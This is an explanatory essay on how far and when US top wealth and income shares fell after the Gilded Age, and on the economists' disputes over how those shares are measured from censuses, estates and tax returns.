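# The fall in American wealth concentration after the Gilded Age, its causes, and what it implies for AI

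## What was the Gilded Age, and how is inequality measured?

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a small number of Americans owned a very large part of the country's wealth. Their share fell between about 1929 and the late 1970s (here called the mid-century levelling) and has risen since. Economists disagree about how far it fell and why. Some credit progressive taxes, unions, wage rules, support for home ownership or antitrust suits, while others think depression and war caused most of the fall. This disagreement matters now because artificial intelligence (AI) may move income from workers to the owners of software and machines, and anyone who wants to bring back an old remedy needs to know whether it worked the first time.

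The Gilded Age was the period of fast industrial growth and large new fortunes in the United States from about 1870 to 1900. Its name comes from a satirical novel that Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner published in 1873. Some economists extend the period to 1913, and the economist Paul Krugman (2025) counts everything between the Civil War and the First World War. Railways were the central industry. Track mileage tripled between 1860 and 1880, and by 1897 railway shares and bonds came to $10.6 billion, when the national debt was $1.2 billion. Wall Street grew largely by selling those securities. Macmillan's *Railroads and the Rise of New Industries*, a university textbook, presents Jay Gould in railways, Andrew Carnegie in steel and John D. Rockefeller in oil as the men who set the pattern. Rockefeller's lawyers also created the trust, the characteristic legal device of the period. According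 to the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)*, the stockholders of all the Standard Oil companies exchanged their shares for certificates in 1882, and the nine trustees who received the shares ran the whole group as one monopoly.

The federal government taxed these fortunes very little. Congress repealed the Civil War income tax in 1872 and passed a new one in 1894, of 2 percent on incomes over $4,000, but the Supreme Court struck it down almost at once, according to the National Archives' *16th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*. The government relied instead on tariffs and taxes on land, and Jacobson, Raub and Johnson point out in *The Estate Tax* that both fell mainly on farmers and left the wealth of industrialists relatively untouched. Real wages grew by about 40 percent between 1860 and 1890, but workers had little power to bargain for more. When railway workers in several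 states went on strike in 1877 after repeated wage cuts, militias and federal troops put the strike down, and well over a hundred people died. Even at the end of the 1920s, according to Milestone Documents' *National Labor Relations Act*, organising had largely failed except among the most skilled workers. Politicians did notice the concentration of wealth. Theodore Roosevelt wanted inheritance and income taxes to remedy it, and Woodrow Wilson campaigned in 1912 against men "big enough to own the government of the United States".

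### Wealth, income and the top share

Wealth, or net worth, is the value at one moment of what a household owns minus its debts. Income is what the household takes in over a period, usually a year. A family with a $400,000 house, a $300,000 mortgage and $50,000 in a retirement account has wealth of $150,000, whatever its members earn. Capital income comes from owning things and includes dividends, interest, rent, business profits and gains on assets. Most other income is pay. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. Some capital income is economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to bring a resource into use. A monopolist's extra profit is the usual example, but the owner of a scarce plot in a growing city also collects economic rent.

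Averages don't help much in measuring inequality. Krugman imagines ten middling Americans in a bar, each worth about $250,000. When Elon Musk walks in, the average wealth in the room rises to around $40 billion, though nobody has become richer. So economists mostly use a top share, the percentage of all wealth or all income that belongs to a group at the top. To compute it, they rank households by wealth or income, add up the total for all households, and divide the top group's amount by that total. Here is an invented country of ten households, with all figures in thousands of dollars.

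| Household | Wealth | Wages | Capital income | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 33 | 2 | 35 |
| 5 | 60 | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| 6 | 80 | 51 | 4 | 55 |
| 7 | 100 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| 8 | 200 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 9 | 300 | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| All | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 600 |

Household 10, the top tenth, owns 1,200 of the 2,000 in wealth, so the top 10 percent wealth share is 60 percent. It receives 150 of the 600 in income, a share of 25 percent. The poorer half of the country, households 1 to 5, also receives 25 percent of the income but owns only 6 percent of the wealth.

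The gap between 60 and 25 arises because wages reach nearly everybody, while wealth piles up only where a household has something left to save or somebody to inherit from. Even middle-class Americans, Krugman observes, typically own the equity in their houses, a retirement account and not much else. In the table every household earns 5 percent on its wealth, so household 10 gets 60 percent of the capital income, just as it has 60 percent of the wealth. But it gets only 18 percent of the wages. Its share of total income has to lie somewhere between 18 and 60, and since wages are five sixths of all income it lies much nearer to 18:

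(5/6 × 18) + (1/6 × 60) = 25 percent.

A fall in the labour share can raise the top income share by itself. In the same example, if capital income grows from a sixth of all income to a half, and each household keeps its old share of total wages and of total capital income, household 10's share of total income rises to 39 percent.

In real countries, unlike in the table, the richest 1 percent by wealth and the richest 1 percent by income overlap but are not all the same people. A retired farmer may have valuable land and a small income, while a young surgeon may have a high income, few assets and student debts.

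A top share is also a ratio, so it can fall while nobody outside the top group gains anything. Suppose household 10 keeps all its wealth in company stock and stock prices halve. It now owns 600 out of 1,400, and the top share has dropped from 60 to 43 percent, although households 1 to 9 have what they had before. If stock prices hold instead and the other nine households double their wealth from 800 to 1,600, household 10 owns 1,200 out of 2,800, which is also 43 percent. The top share is the same in both cases, and much of the argument about the mid-century levelling is about which case the levelling resembled.

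### Before and after tax

Pretax income is income before taxes and government transfers, and posttax income is income after both. The marginal tax rate is the rate on the last dollar of income, and the effective tax rate is total tax as a share of total income.

Suppose the ten-household country doesn't tax the first $50,000 of a household's income, taxes the next $50,000 at 20 percent, and taxes everything above $100,000 at 40 percent. Household 10, with $150,000, faces a marginal rate of 40 percent. It pays $10,000 on its middle slice of income and $20,000 on its top slice, so its effective rate is 20 percent. The government raises $50,000 and gives $10,000 to each of the five poorest households. Household 10's share of pretax income is 25 percent, but its share of posttax income is 20 percent. The IRS, the federal tax agency, lists rates of up to 77 percent for 1918, but these were also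 marginal rates, and the highest applied only to the last slice of the very largest incomes.

Household 10's share of wealth hardly changes when it pays its income tax, because the tax affects a fortune slowly, by leaving the owner less to save each year. Some growth in fortunes is not taxed as income at all. If household 10's stock rises in value by $200,000 and it sells none of it, it has an unrealised gain, which raises its wealth share to 64 percent but leaves its taxable income unchanged. The estate tax, in force since 1916, taxes wealth directly, but only what a person leaves at death above an exemption, initially $50,000 according to Jacobson and colleagues.

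### Finding the rich in the records

Wealth is harder to measure in a real country than in the ten-household example, because the rich are few and hard to sample, and some of them hide assets abroad. Krugman estimates that a survey of 10,000 Americans might reach one member of the richest 0.01 percent. Researchers therefore rely on tax records, and they have two main ways of estimating wealth from them.

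The estate multiplier method estimates the wealth of the living from the estates of people who die. If one in fifty people of a certain age dies in a given year, researchers count each estate from that age group as about fifty living owners. Government statisticians have compiled tables of estate tax returns since the tax began in 1916. According to Jacobson and colleagues, scholars such as Horst Mendershausen and Robert Lampman made the first wealth estimates from those tables, before the government published its own for 1962.

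The capitalisation method estimates wealth from income. If household 10's tax return shows $60,000 of dividends, and shares yield 5 percent on average, a researcher multiplies the dividends by 20 and estimates that the household's shares are worth $1.2 million. The method's weak point is the assumed yield. If household 10's shares pay 6 percent, they are worth only $1 million, and the estimate is a fifth too high.

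Neither method works for the Gilded Age, because the tax returns it needs do not exist. The income tax came back only in 1913, and less than 1 percent of the population paid it that year. For earlier decades, historians must use other evidence, and their figures are less certain.

Estimates of wealth concentration also depend on whether they count pensions. Most households have a claim on a pension, but it is not obvious whether a promise of future payments is wealth. If each of the ten households also had a pension promise worth $50,000, total wealth would rise to $2.5 million, household 10 would own $1.25 million of it, and the top share would fall from 60 percent to 50. Krugman notes that the estimates showing smaller rises in concentration since 1980 are the ones that add some pension benefits, including Social Security, to the wealth of lower- and middle-class people. He thinks this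 debate is beside the point when the subject is the enormous growth of the largest fortunes, and he may well be right about that. The debate is harder to dismiss for the earlier fall in concentration, because Social Security began only in 1935, so counting its promises as wealth makes the measured fall larger.

### Laws and events, 1890 to 1986

- 1890: President Benjamin Harrison signs the Sherman Anti-Trust Act on 2 July.
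- 1895: The Supreme Court strikes down the income tax of 1894 by five votes to four.
- 1913: The states ratify the Sixteenth Amendment, which allows a federal income tax; the National Archives dates this to 3 February.
- 1916: Congress enacts the federal estate tax.
- 1929: Share prices crash in October; Richardson, Komai and colleagues, in *Stock Market Crash of 1929*, put the bottom in the summer of 1932, 89 percent below the peak.
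- 1935: President Franklin Roosevelt signs the Wagner Act, on the right to join unions, on 5 July (the date in the NLRB's *1935 passage of the Wagner Act*) and the Social Security Act on 14 August.
- 1938: Roosevelt signs the Fair Labor Standards Act, which includes a minimum wage, on 25 June, as Grossman, in *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, relates.
- 1942–45: Congress extends the income tax to nearly 75 percent of workers, by the figure in the Department of Labor's *The Revenue Act of 1942*, and the National War Labor Board controls most wages.
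- 1947: Congress passes the Taft-Hartley Act, on the conduct of unions, over President Truman's veto in June.
- 1981 and 1986: Two tax acts cut the top statutory income tax rate from 70 to 28 percent, as Burman, Gale and Weiner, in *Six Tax Laws Later*, report.

Five of these ten entries fall between 1916 and 1945, and the most crowded stretch is the sixteen years from 1929. In those years the country went through a stock market collapse, a depression and a world war, while Congress passed the main labour laws, Social Security and the wartime taxes. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these events and laws.

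### What economists disagree about

Researchers dispute the size of the fall partly because, as noted above, they use different records, assume different yields and disagree about pensions. They also disagree about the starting point. In *Unequal Gains*, Lindert and Williamson (2016) reconstruct American incomes back to colonial times and find two great waves of rising income inequality, from 1774 to 1860 and from the 1970s to the present. If their dating is right, incomes were already very unequal before the Gilded Age, which was then less of a break with an equal past than its name suggests. Wealth and income need not have followed the same path, though, and a good deal of confusion comes from comparing one author's wealth estimate with another's income estimate.

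Pay inequality can also be confused with wealth inequality. The pay of welders and managers can become more equal while the same few families still own the steel mills. Economists call the sharp narrowing of wage differences in the 1940s the Great Compression, but it was only one part of the mid-century fall in inequality.

The cause of the fall is harder to settle. If the crash and the war caused it, top shares should have dropped steeply in a few bad years, and should also have dropped in other countries that suffered the same shocks under different laws. If taxes and unions caused it, the timing should follow the laws, and concentration should return once Congress weakens them. Perhaps both mattered, and the shocks broke the large fortunes before taxes kept new ones from growing. Lindert and Williamson argue that no fundamental law of capitalist development drives inequality, which instead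 moves with occasional shifts in five basic forces, including demography. Their account leaves room for policy to matter, but a law passed in the same decade as a fall in the top share may not have caused it.

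## How concentrated were income and wealth before 1913?

Measuring how far top income and wealth shares fell in the twentieth century requires knowing how high they were before it. No annual tax returns cover the Gilded Age, so historians use records that officials collected for other purposes.

For wealth, the best of these are the federal censuses of 1860 and 1870. In 1870 the marshals recorded the full market value of each person's real estate, without subtracting any mortgage. They also recorded "personal estate" worth $100 or more, which included bonds, shares, livestock, silver plate and furniture but not clothes. The figures therefore measure assets, not net worth, so a farmer deep in debt looks as rich as a debt-free neighbour with the same property.

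Probate records, which are court inventories of dead people's property, date back to colonial times. But many estates never came before a court, and Williamson and Lindert warn in *Long Term Trends in American Wealth Inequality* that the very poor are often seriously underrepresented. They also average the records over several years, because the death of one rich merchant can change the result in a small sample.

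### How a social table works

Historians estimate the concentration of income with social tables, which don't require data on any individual household's income. Suppose a town has 100 households. A tax list shows 90 labourers and 10 merchants, and old account books suggest that a labourer earned about $300 a year and a merchant about $2,700. Each group earned about $27,000 in total, so the merchants, the richest tenth of households, had half of the town's income.

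A social table gives everyone in a class the class average, so it can be right about the top 10 percent's share and badly wrong about the top 1 percent's. In this table the richest 1 percent is one merchant with $2,700 out of $54,000, a share of 5 percent. But if one merchant really made $9,000 and the other nine made $2,000 each, the merchants' total would be the same and the top 1 percent's share would be almost 17 percent.

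Lindert and Williamson (2014), in *American Incomes 1650-1870*, reduce the problem by using finer classes. They sort free households into groups ranging from officials and professionals down to menial labourers, and separate them by region and by town and country. For 1774 they took occupations from local tax lists and directories, pay rates from a historian's collection of figures in colonial newspapers and business accounts, and property from probate inventories. They also include enslaved people, counting what owners let them consume as their income. They leave out Native Americans for lack of evidence, and call their results only "controlled conjectures".

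### Income: a steep rise, then a plateau

By these tables, the richest 1 percent of Americans received 8.5 percent of all income in 1774, which made the colonies more equal than any other rich place Lindert and Williamson know of. By 1860 income inequality had risen about as much as it has since the late 1970s, but the earlier rise was spread much more widely, as skilled workers pulled away from the unskilled, cities from the countryside, the North from the South, and free people from slaves. In the 1860s emancipation and the Confederacy's defeat narrowed the gaps within the South, and the real incomes of Black Southerners rose by about 30 percent. But gaps widened within the North and between the regions, so national inequality did not fall.

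Lindert and Williamson see inequality as staying high from 1870 to the First World War, without large long-term changes. This seems at first to conflict with the top 1 percent's share of income, which was 9.8 percent in 1870 and, on the usual estimate, 17.8 percent in 1910. The 1910 estimate comes from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who built the best-known series of top incomes from tax returns with Emmanuel Saez. The economist Vincent Geloso has a lower estimate. Both appear in the slides of Geloso (2025), *The First Egalitarian Enrichment*, and the shares of everybody else can be found by subtraction.

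| Share of income, percent | 1870 | 1910, Piketty and Saez | 1910, Geloso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 9.8 | 17.8 | 15.8 |
| Next 9 percent | 29.5 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| Bottom 90 percent | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.5 |

In Piketty and Saez's figures, the share of the bottom 90 percent fell by about one percentage point in forty years. Nearly all of the top 1 percent's gain came from the next 9 percent. The plateau therefore fairly describes the gap between the top tenth and everyone else, but not the shift within the top tenth.

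Wage data are consistent with the plateau. The pay of skilled and white-collar workers rose only slightly relative to that of common labourers between 1860 and 1900, according to Bailey, Boustan and Collins's *Introduction* to a volume on historical labour markets. They note that Lindert and Williamson themselves call the rise in inequality from 1870 to 1910 "modest and mixed" and the evidence "tentative". *Inequality, Capital and Many Other Things in the 21st Century (and Before)* (Geloso 2016), a review of Lindert and Williamson's book, summarises their explanation for why fast industrial growth did not widen the gaps further. They argue that immigrants pushed down unskilled wages, but inflows of capital offset part of the effect. The West and Midwest also converged with the North, and Black earnings caught up a little despite discriminatory laws.

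The near doubling at the very top needs more caution, because the 1870 figure comes from a social table and the 1910 figure from tax returns. A table of class averages tends to understate the top 1 percent's share, so part of the rise could come from the change in method. But tax data alone also suggest a rise. *Income Inequality in the United States in the Late 1860s* (Stelzner 2015) uses returns from the income tax collected during and just after the Civil War to extend Piketty and Saez's series backwards. It finds that top shares in the late 1860s were about as low as in the late 1970s, which implies that the richest Americans drew away from the rest at some point between the Civil War and 1913.

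### Did prices cancel the rise?

Geloso accepts that the top 1 percent gained in dollars but argues that dollar figures are misleading. He and Lindert built two price indexes, one for what the poorest 40 percent of households bought and one for what the richest 1 percent bought. Poor families spent much of their budget on food, which became cheaper as railways spread and food processing improved. Rich families spent heavily on servants, whose wages rose along with factory wages. The cost of living for the poor therefore fell relative to that of the rich, by a factor of about 1.2 between 1870 and 1910.

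Geloso applies this correction to the ratio between the average income of the top 1 percent and that of the bottom 90 percent. With Piketty and Saez's figure for 1910, the ratio grew by 85.3 percent before the correction and 53.7 percent after it. With Geloso's own figure for 1910, it grew by 51.8 percent before the correction and 25.9 percent after it. The correction divides the ratio by the same price factor in both cases, but it removes half of the rise with his figure and only a little over a third with Piketty and Saez's. The claim that cheaper goods halved the rise in inequality therefore depends on accepting his income figures.

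The income estimate for 1910 is the weak point in the Piketty and Saez version. Piketty projected it back from tax data for 1913 (the top 1 percent) and 1917 (the top 10 percent). In Econlib's *Did Inequality Fall Between 1870 and 1910?*, Geloso argues that those data exaggerate the top shares. State and local employees, who were about 5 percent of the workforce and better paid than average, did not have to file federal returns until 1938. Piketty and Saez also set total income at 80 percent of a national accounts measure, although the average in their own data was 82.7 percent, and understating total income makes every top share too large. Geloso's own version depends on the assumptions he and his co-authors used instead. Bailey and colleagues mention that revision and say that work to resolve the questions "is ongoing".

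Both versions also apply a price index for the poorest 40 percent to the poorest 90 percent. A shopkeeper at the 80th percentile presumably spent a smaller share of his income on food than a labourer did, so the correction is probably too large for him. As Geloso told the Hoover Institution (2025) seminar where he presented the slides, the whole period has only two estimates, one at each end.

Geloso's further corrections, which together eliminate the rise, are harder to accept. One of them counts longer lives as income. Poor children of 1910 could expect to live about six years longer than those of 1870, and Geloso converts the extra years into an annuity worth 6 to 8 percent of a worker's yearly earnings. Longer life was a real gain, but it did not change who received the income of 1910. Another correction allows for tax evasion by people on low incomes, whom the tax authorities hardly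 checked. The evidence for it includes Delaware returns from 1926 to 1938, which show nearly 21 times as many people with incomes under $2,000 filing with the state as with the federal government, but these returns date from well after 1910.

The best-supported part of Geloso's case concerns living standards. He estimates that the incomes of the bottom 90 percent grew by 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year from 1870 to 1910, enough to more than double them in forty years. A rising top share did not mean that ordinary people were getting poorer. But income growth does not show who owned assets such as railways, so measuring the concentration of ownership requires data on wealth.

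### Wealth: one observation and a multiplier

Williamson and Lindert concluded from census samples and probate records that wealth concentration rose steeply before the Civil War, fastest in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. Slave emancipation then made wealth more equal within the South but opened a new gap between South and North. After that, they found about six decades of high inequality "with no evidence of trend". Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* instead shows the top 1 percent's share of wealth climbing from 32 percent in 1870 to 45 percent in 1910.

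Richard Sutch (2017) tried to reproduce Piketty's American wealth series from Piketty's published spreadsheets in *The One Percent across Two Centuries*. He found that the nineteenth-century figures for the top 1 percent rest on one mid-century observation, Lee Soltow's estimate for 1870. Soltow drew his sample by marking a spot on the screen of a microfilm reader, cranking through all 1,761 rolls of the 1870 census half a turn at a time, and recording each adult man whose name stopped under the spot. The richest 1 percent of the men in his sample owned 27 percent of all assets.

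Piketty multiplied this by 1.2, to convert from individuals to households, and got 32. He got his value for 1810 by drawing a straight line between an estimate for 1774, which he moved to 1770, and Soltow's figure for 1860, again multiplied by 1.2. Piketty and Saez later charted a value for 1890, in the middle of the Gilded Age, which also comes from a straight line, between 1870 and 1910.

The multiplier comes from data for 1962, when the richest households owned a larger share than the richest individuals did, perhaps because many wealthy couples divided their property. In 1870 fewer than 2 percent of wives reported any wealth of their own. Counting all adults in that year therefore adds millions of wives with nothing, and the top 1 percent of adults includes people from far more rich households than the top 1 percent of households does. In a sample of more than 75,000 households from the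 1870 census, Sutch found that the top 1 percent of adults held 39.8 percent of wealth and the top 1 percent of households 27.8 percent. He concludes that the multiplier should have been 0.7. That is a little too low, since Soltow counted only men. Among men aged 20 and over, Sutch's share is 30.9 percent, which implies a multiplier of about 0.9. Either multiplier would have lowered the estimate, but Piketty raised it.

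The top 10 percent series has a worse defect. For 1910 to 1950 and for 1970, Piketty added 36 points to the top 1 percent share, and for 1960 he added 35.6. The series assumes that the next 9 percent held a nearly constant share, so it cannot show whether that share rose or fell. For 1870 he used Soltow's 71 percent, this time without a multiplier. With the multiplier, the top tenth's share would have been 85 percent in 1870, above the 81 percent for 1910, and the series would show concentration falling during the Gilded Age.

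Sutch's estimate of 27.8 percent for 1870 still stands, as do the annual tax-based estimates that begin in 1913. He connects them with a dashed line. The share probably did rise over those years. Piketty's value for 1910 is an average of estate tax estimates for 1916 to 1919, and without the multiplier it comes to about 38 percent, ten points above 1870. But the 1870 figure comes from census marshals' notes of people's assets and the later one from lawyers' inventories of estates, so the two are not directly comparable. 1870 was also an unusual starting year. Emancipation was five years old, freed people had had little chance to acquire property, and their former owners had just lost a great deal. No record shows whether any rise came in the 1870s or after 1900.

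### The largest fortunes, then and now

Sutch's sample implies that the top 1 percent of 1870 was about 75,000 households, a group so large that fortunes like Gould's or Rockefeller's barely show in it. In *We Need to Tax Billionaires*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Gabriel Zucman (2026) follows a much smaller group from 1850 onward, the richest 0.00001 percent of American households, or one in ten million. That was 4 households in 1913 and is 19 in 2026. He divides their total wealth by national income.

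In 2026, 19 households own assets worth 12 percent of what the whole country earns in a year, the highest ratio on record, according to Benzinga's *America's Richest Have Never Controlled This Much of the Nation's Income* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. From the 1950s to the 1990s the ratio never exceeded 1 percent. Benzinga's headline wrongly presents it as the households' share of the nation's income. The group's share of all household wealth is smaller but has grown just as sharply, from 0.1 percent in 1982 to 1.8 percent in 2024, as Quartz reported from Zucman's figures.

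By this measure, concentration at the top was less extreme in the Gilded Age than it is today. Krugman (2026) reaches the same result with a different method. He compares the 5 richest Americans on the first Forbes list, from 1918, with the 15 richest in 2025, because the population has more than tripled. He finds that the modern group's wealth is much larger relative to both total wealth and GDP. A year earlier, in a Stone Center (2025) essay, he judged that the richest few hundred or few thousand Americans held about the same share of wealth as their counterparts around 1900. Both statements can be true if the record concentration is confined to a very small group.

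Ranking individuals is more error-prone. In the same 2025 essay, Krugman wrote that Rockefeller, adjusted for inflation, was probably richer than Elon Musk, but inflation alone cannot produce that ranking. Forbes put Rockefeller's fortune at about $1.2 billion in 1918, and consumer prices have risen roughly twentyfold since, so it would be worth about $25 billion today. Each of Zucman's 19 households had at least $45 billion in 2024, according to Common Dreams, so Rockefeller would not make the list. He appears to rival Musk only when each fortune is measured against the economy of its day, which was far smaller in 1918 even after adjusting for prices. Purchasing power measures how well he could live, while his share of the economy is a better guide to how much of the country he could buy. Both measures rely on uncertain estimates of the fortunes themselves, and because the 1913 group has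 only four households, an error in the estimate of Rockefeller's holdings would shift Zucman's figure for the whole group.

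## How far did top shares fall after 1913, and when?

Tax records cover the richest Americans for almost every year since the income tax of 1913 and the estate tax of 1916, but economists have no such record for the Gilded Age. *Top Wealth Shares in the United States, 1916-2000* (Kopczuk and Saez, 2004) builds a long series of wealth shares from estates, and *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (Saez and Zucman, 2015) builds one from capital income. A third series measures income. In all three, the top shares of the 1970s are about half those of the 1920s, or less. The top 1 percent's share of wealth fell mostly in the early 1930s, while its share of income fell mostly during the Second World War, though some economists think the tax records exaggerate the wartime fall.

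### From the dead to the living

The estate multiplier method treats the people who die in a given year as a sample of the living. Suppose 200 men aged 65 to 69 die and leave $1 million each, after debts. If 1 in 50 men of that age dies each year, they represent 10,000 living men, who own $10 billion. A researcher repeats this for each age group and sex, ranks the estimated living owners by wealth, and counts down from the richest until she reaches 1 percent of all adults. Their combined wealth, divided by total household wealth from the national balance sheets, is the top 1 percent's share.

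The result depends heavily on the death rate, and the rich live longer than other people. If only 1 in 80 of the wealthy men in the example dies each year, the 200 estates stand for 16,000 men with $16 billion, and a multiplier of 50 misses more than a third of their wealth. Kopczuk and Saez therefore lower the ordinary death rates, using the mortality gap between college-educated white Americans and the population as a whole. They apply the same correction to every year from 1916 to 2000, so a change in the gap would distort their trend. They checked life insurance records for such a change and found no significant narrowing. Later research shows the gap widening, but mostly after the 1970s.

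Even with the right average death rate, the method gives wrong estimates if death is related to wealth among rich people of the same age and sex. This happens when people spend heavily on a last illness, or give money to their children once they know they are dying. The law limits the second problem by counting gifts made in the last two or three years of life as part of the estate. Evasion also seems to have been modest. Audits found about 10 percent of wealth missing from the returns of 1940–41, and 2 to 4 percent in 1982 and 1992. If evasion did decline, the early shares are understated more than the later ones, and the true fall was slightly larger than the measured one.

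The method is also noisy for younger rich people, because each death among them represents many living people. Saez and Zucman extended the estate series and found that the top 0.1 percent's share jumped by three percentage points in 2011. They suggest that Steve Jobs's death may account for the jump. A man who dies at 56 represents 200 living people in the estimate, so Jobs's $7 billion fortune would be counted as $1.4 trillion, about 3 percent of all American wealth.

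The estate tax exempted most estates, and in 1929 the returns represented only the richest 0.43 percent of adults. Kopczuk and Saez estimated the rest of the top 1 percent with a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people above a given fortune shrinks by a constant factor each time the fortune doubles. Their figures for the top 1 percent before 1946 are therefore partly extrapolated, though those for the top 0.1 percent come from actual returns.

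### From income to wealth

The capitalisation method estimates wealth from the income that living people report. If American households own shares worth $200 billion and report $10 billion of dividends, each dollar of dividends represents $20 of shares. Saez and Zucman sort taxable capital income into nine categories and calculate a separate multiplier for each category in each year. In 2000 the multiplier was 25 for interest and 37 for rents but only 7 for partnership profits, which are partly pay for the partners' work.

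Some assets, chiefly people's own homes and their pensions, produce no taxable income. For recent decades, Saez and Zucman estimate home values from the property taxes owners report, and they spread pension wealth across families according to their wages and pension payments. They have no files of individual returns from before 1962, so for those years they capitalise the income of whole groups, such as the 1 percent with the highest incomes, and adjust because these are not quite the wealthiest 1 percent. They also assume that each group held the same fraction of housing and pensions as in 1962–66. They judge the possible error small, because pensions were rare before 1962 and 70 to 80 percent of household wealth did produce taxable income.

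The method assumes that everybody earns the same reported return on the same kind of asset. Suppose the rich own half of the $200 billion of shares, in companies that pay out 2 percent a year, and everybody else owns the other half, in companies that pay 8 percent. Total dividends are still $10 billion, but the rich report only $2 billion of them, so the method gives an estimate of $40 billion for their shares when they own $100 billion. If the two yields are reversed, the estimate is $160 billion. Random differences in return cause smaller errors. Saez and Zucman calculate that if individual returns were spread evenly between zero and twice the average, the method would overstate a top share by 8.6 percent, so a true share of 20 percent would be estimated at 21.7 percent.

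They tested the assumption in places where wealth and income are both on record. Charitable foundations must report both, and between 1985 and 2009 the largest 1 percent of foundations held 62.8 percent of all foundation wealth, against an estimate of 62.2 percent from their income. A test on people who died in 1976 is more relevant to the mid-century, because the top income tax rate was then 70 percent, which gave the rich a strong reason to hold stocks that paid no dividends. The richest 0.1 percent of them had earned a dividend yield of 4.7 percent, slightly below the average of 5.1 percent. Both results support the assumption, but no test covers the 1920s or 1930s, when top wealth shares fell most, so applying it to those years is an extrapolation.

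### Wealth: most of the fall came by 1932

These are Kopczuk and Saez's estimates from estates, with the last column found by subtraction.

| Share of all wealth, percent | Top 1 percent | Top 0.1 percent | Rest of the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 38.1 | 21.0 | 17.1 |
| 1929 | 36.8 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| 1932 | 28.4 | 14.7 | 13.7 |
| 1939 | 26.0 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| 1945 | 24.6 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
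| 1960 | 25.2 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| 1976 | 19.3 | 7.4 | 11.9 |

The top 1 percent's share of wealth reached a low of 22.6 percent in 1949, about 14 points below 1929. More than 8 of those points had gone by 1932, when stocks, which the rich mostly owned, had collapsed in value. The size of the early drop is uncertain because the series jumps by about three points between years in the late 1920s and peaks at 40.3 percent in 1930, the year after the crash. But noise can't plausibly explain the whole drop, since the share never again reached 32 percent.

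The losses were heaviest at the very top. Between 1929 and 1949 the top 0.1 percent's share of wealth fell by 11.8 percentage points, while the share of the rest of the top 1 percent fell by 2.4. During the war, from 1939 to 1945, the top 0.1 percent lost 2.6 points and the rest of the top 1 percent gained 1.3, so the top 1 percent's total share hardly changed. The richest 0.01 percent were about 1,000 times as wealthy as the average adult in 1916 and about 330 times as wealthy in 1949.

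After 1949 the top 1 percent's share recovered a little and stayed between 22 and 26 percent until the early 1970s. It then dropped again, to 19.3 percent in 1976, as stock prices fell. The mid-century levelling of wealth therefore happened in two stages, and the second fall was less than half the size of the first.

Saez and Zucman's capitalised series has much the same shape. For the top 0.1 percent, it stays close to the estate series in level and trend from 1916 to 1976, and it reaches its low of 7 percent in 1978. The top 1 percent's share was about 23 percent in 1978, based on a 19-point rise to 42 percent by 2012. That is nearly 4 points above the estate figure for 1976. In the capitalised series, the levelling also lasted longer for the broader population, with the bottom 90 percent's share rising from 16 percent in the early 1930s to 35 percent in the mid-1980s.

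The best reason to believe in the fall is that two methods with different weaknesses have produced nearly the same result. The methods are not wholly independent, however, because for the years before 1945 both divide by estimates of total household wealth that come largely from the same historical balance sheets. An error in the total would therefore affect both. Robert Lampman's early estimates from estate tax data show the top 1 percent's share rebounding in 1939. Kopczuk and Saez find no rebound, and they attribute the difference partly to total wealth, which grew by less than 10 percent between 1933 and 1939 in Lampman's figures and by about 20 percent in theirs.

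Saez and Zucman (2020), in *Trends in US Income and Wealth Inequality*, revised their series after other economists argued that it exaggerated the recent rise. The new version assumes that the wealthy earned a higher interest rate from 2008 onwards and counts more private business wealth, but it follows the old one closely. The dispute is about how far concentration has risen since the 1970s, and it barely affects estimates of the low point. The critics' series, by Smith, Zidar and Zwick, has the same share for the top 0.1 percent in 1978 as Saez and Zucman's.

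### Couples and pensions

The estate series counts individuals, so, like the nineteenth-century figures, it is sensitive to how couples divide their property. If a rich husband puts half his stock in his wife's name, the share held by the top individuals falls, although the family is as rich as before. Women made up about 25 percent of the richest half of 1 percent early in the century and about 45 percent in the 1990s. Kopczuk and Saez cite the economist Anthony Atkinson's calculation that, for a given concentration among families, the top individuals' share is about 20 percent higher if all the rich are single or have spouses with no wealth, and about 20 percent lower if all are couples who split their wealth equally.

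If couples went from one spouse owning everything to an equal split, the individual share would fall by a third. The top 1 percent share fell by nearly half between 1929 and 1976, and the top 0.1 percent share by almost two thirds. Couples never made that full shift, so the division of property can explain only a modest part of the fall, and a smaller part for the largest fortunes.

Leaving out pensions has the opposite effect, making the top share look larger. The estate series excludes Social Security and any pension that ends with its owner's death. Saez and Zucman include pensions that have money set aside to pay them, but not Social Security or unfunded pensions, most of which governments have promised to their own employees. In the 1960s and 1970s, unfunded pensions were worth 10 to 15 percent of household wealth. If none of them belonged to the top 1 percent, counting them would lower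 its 1978 share from about 23 percent to 20 or 21 percent.

Comparing figures from different sources can produce a larger error than either of these. Kopczuk and Saez criticise a series by the economist Edward Wolff that combines estimates from estates with estimates from household surveys. In that series, the top 1 percent's share falls from 34 percent in the 1960s to 20 percent in 1976, then is back above 35 percent by 1989. But the 1976 figure comes from estates and the other two come from surveys, which give higher shares than estates in any given year, so much of the fall and recovery is due to the change of source.

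### Income: the war mattered more

Income is easier to measure than wealth because tax returns report it directly. In *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998*, Piketty and Saez (2003) added up the richest families' income from the government's tables of returns and divided it by total personal income from the national accounts. They count married couples as one unit. Their main series excludes gains from selling assets because people realise them irregularly, perhaps once in a lifetime, but they also publish a series that includes them. Their wage series begins in 1927.

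| Top 1 percent's share, percent | Income, without gains | Income, with gains | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 18.6 | 19.3 | – |
| 1929 | 18.4 | 22.5 | 8.7 |
| 1932 | 15.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 |
| 1939 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 8.2 |
| 1945 | 11.1 | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| 1960 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 5.3 |
| 1978 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

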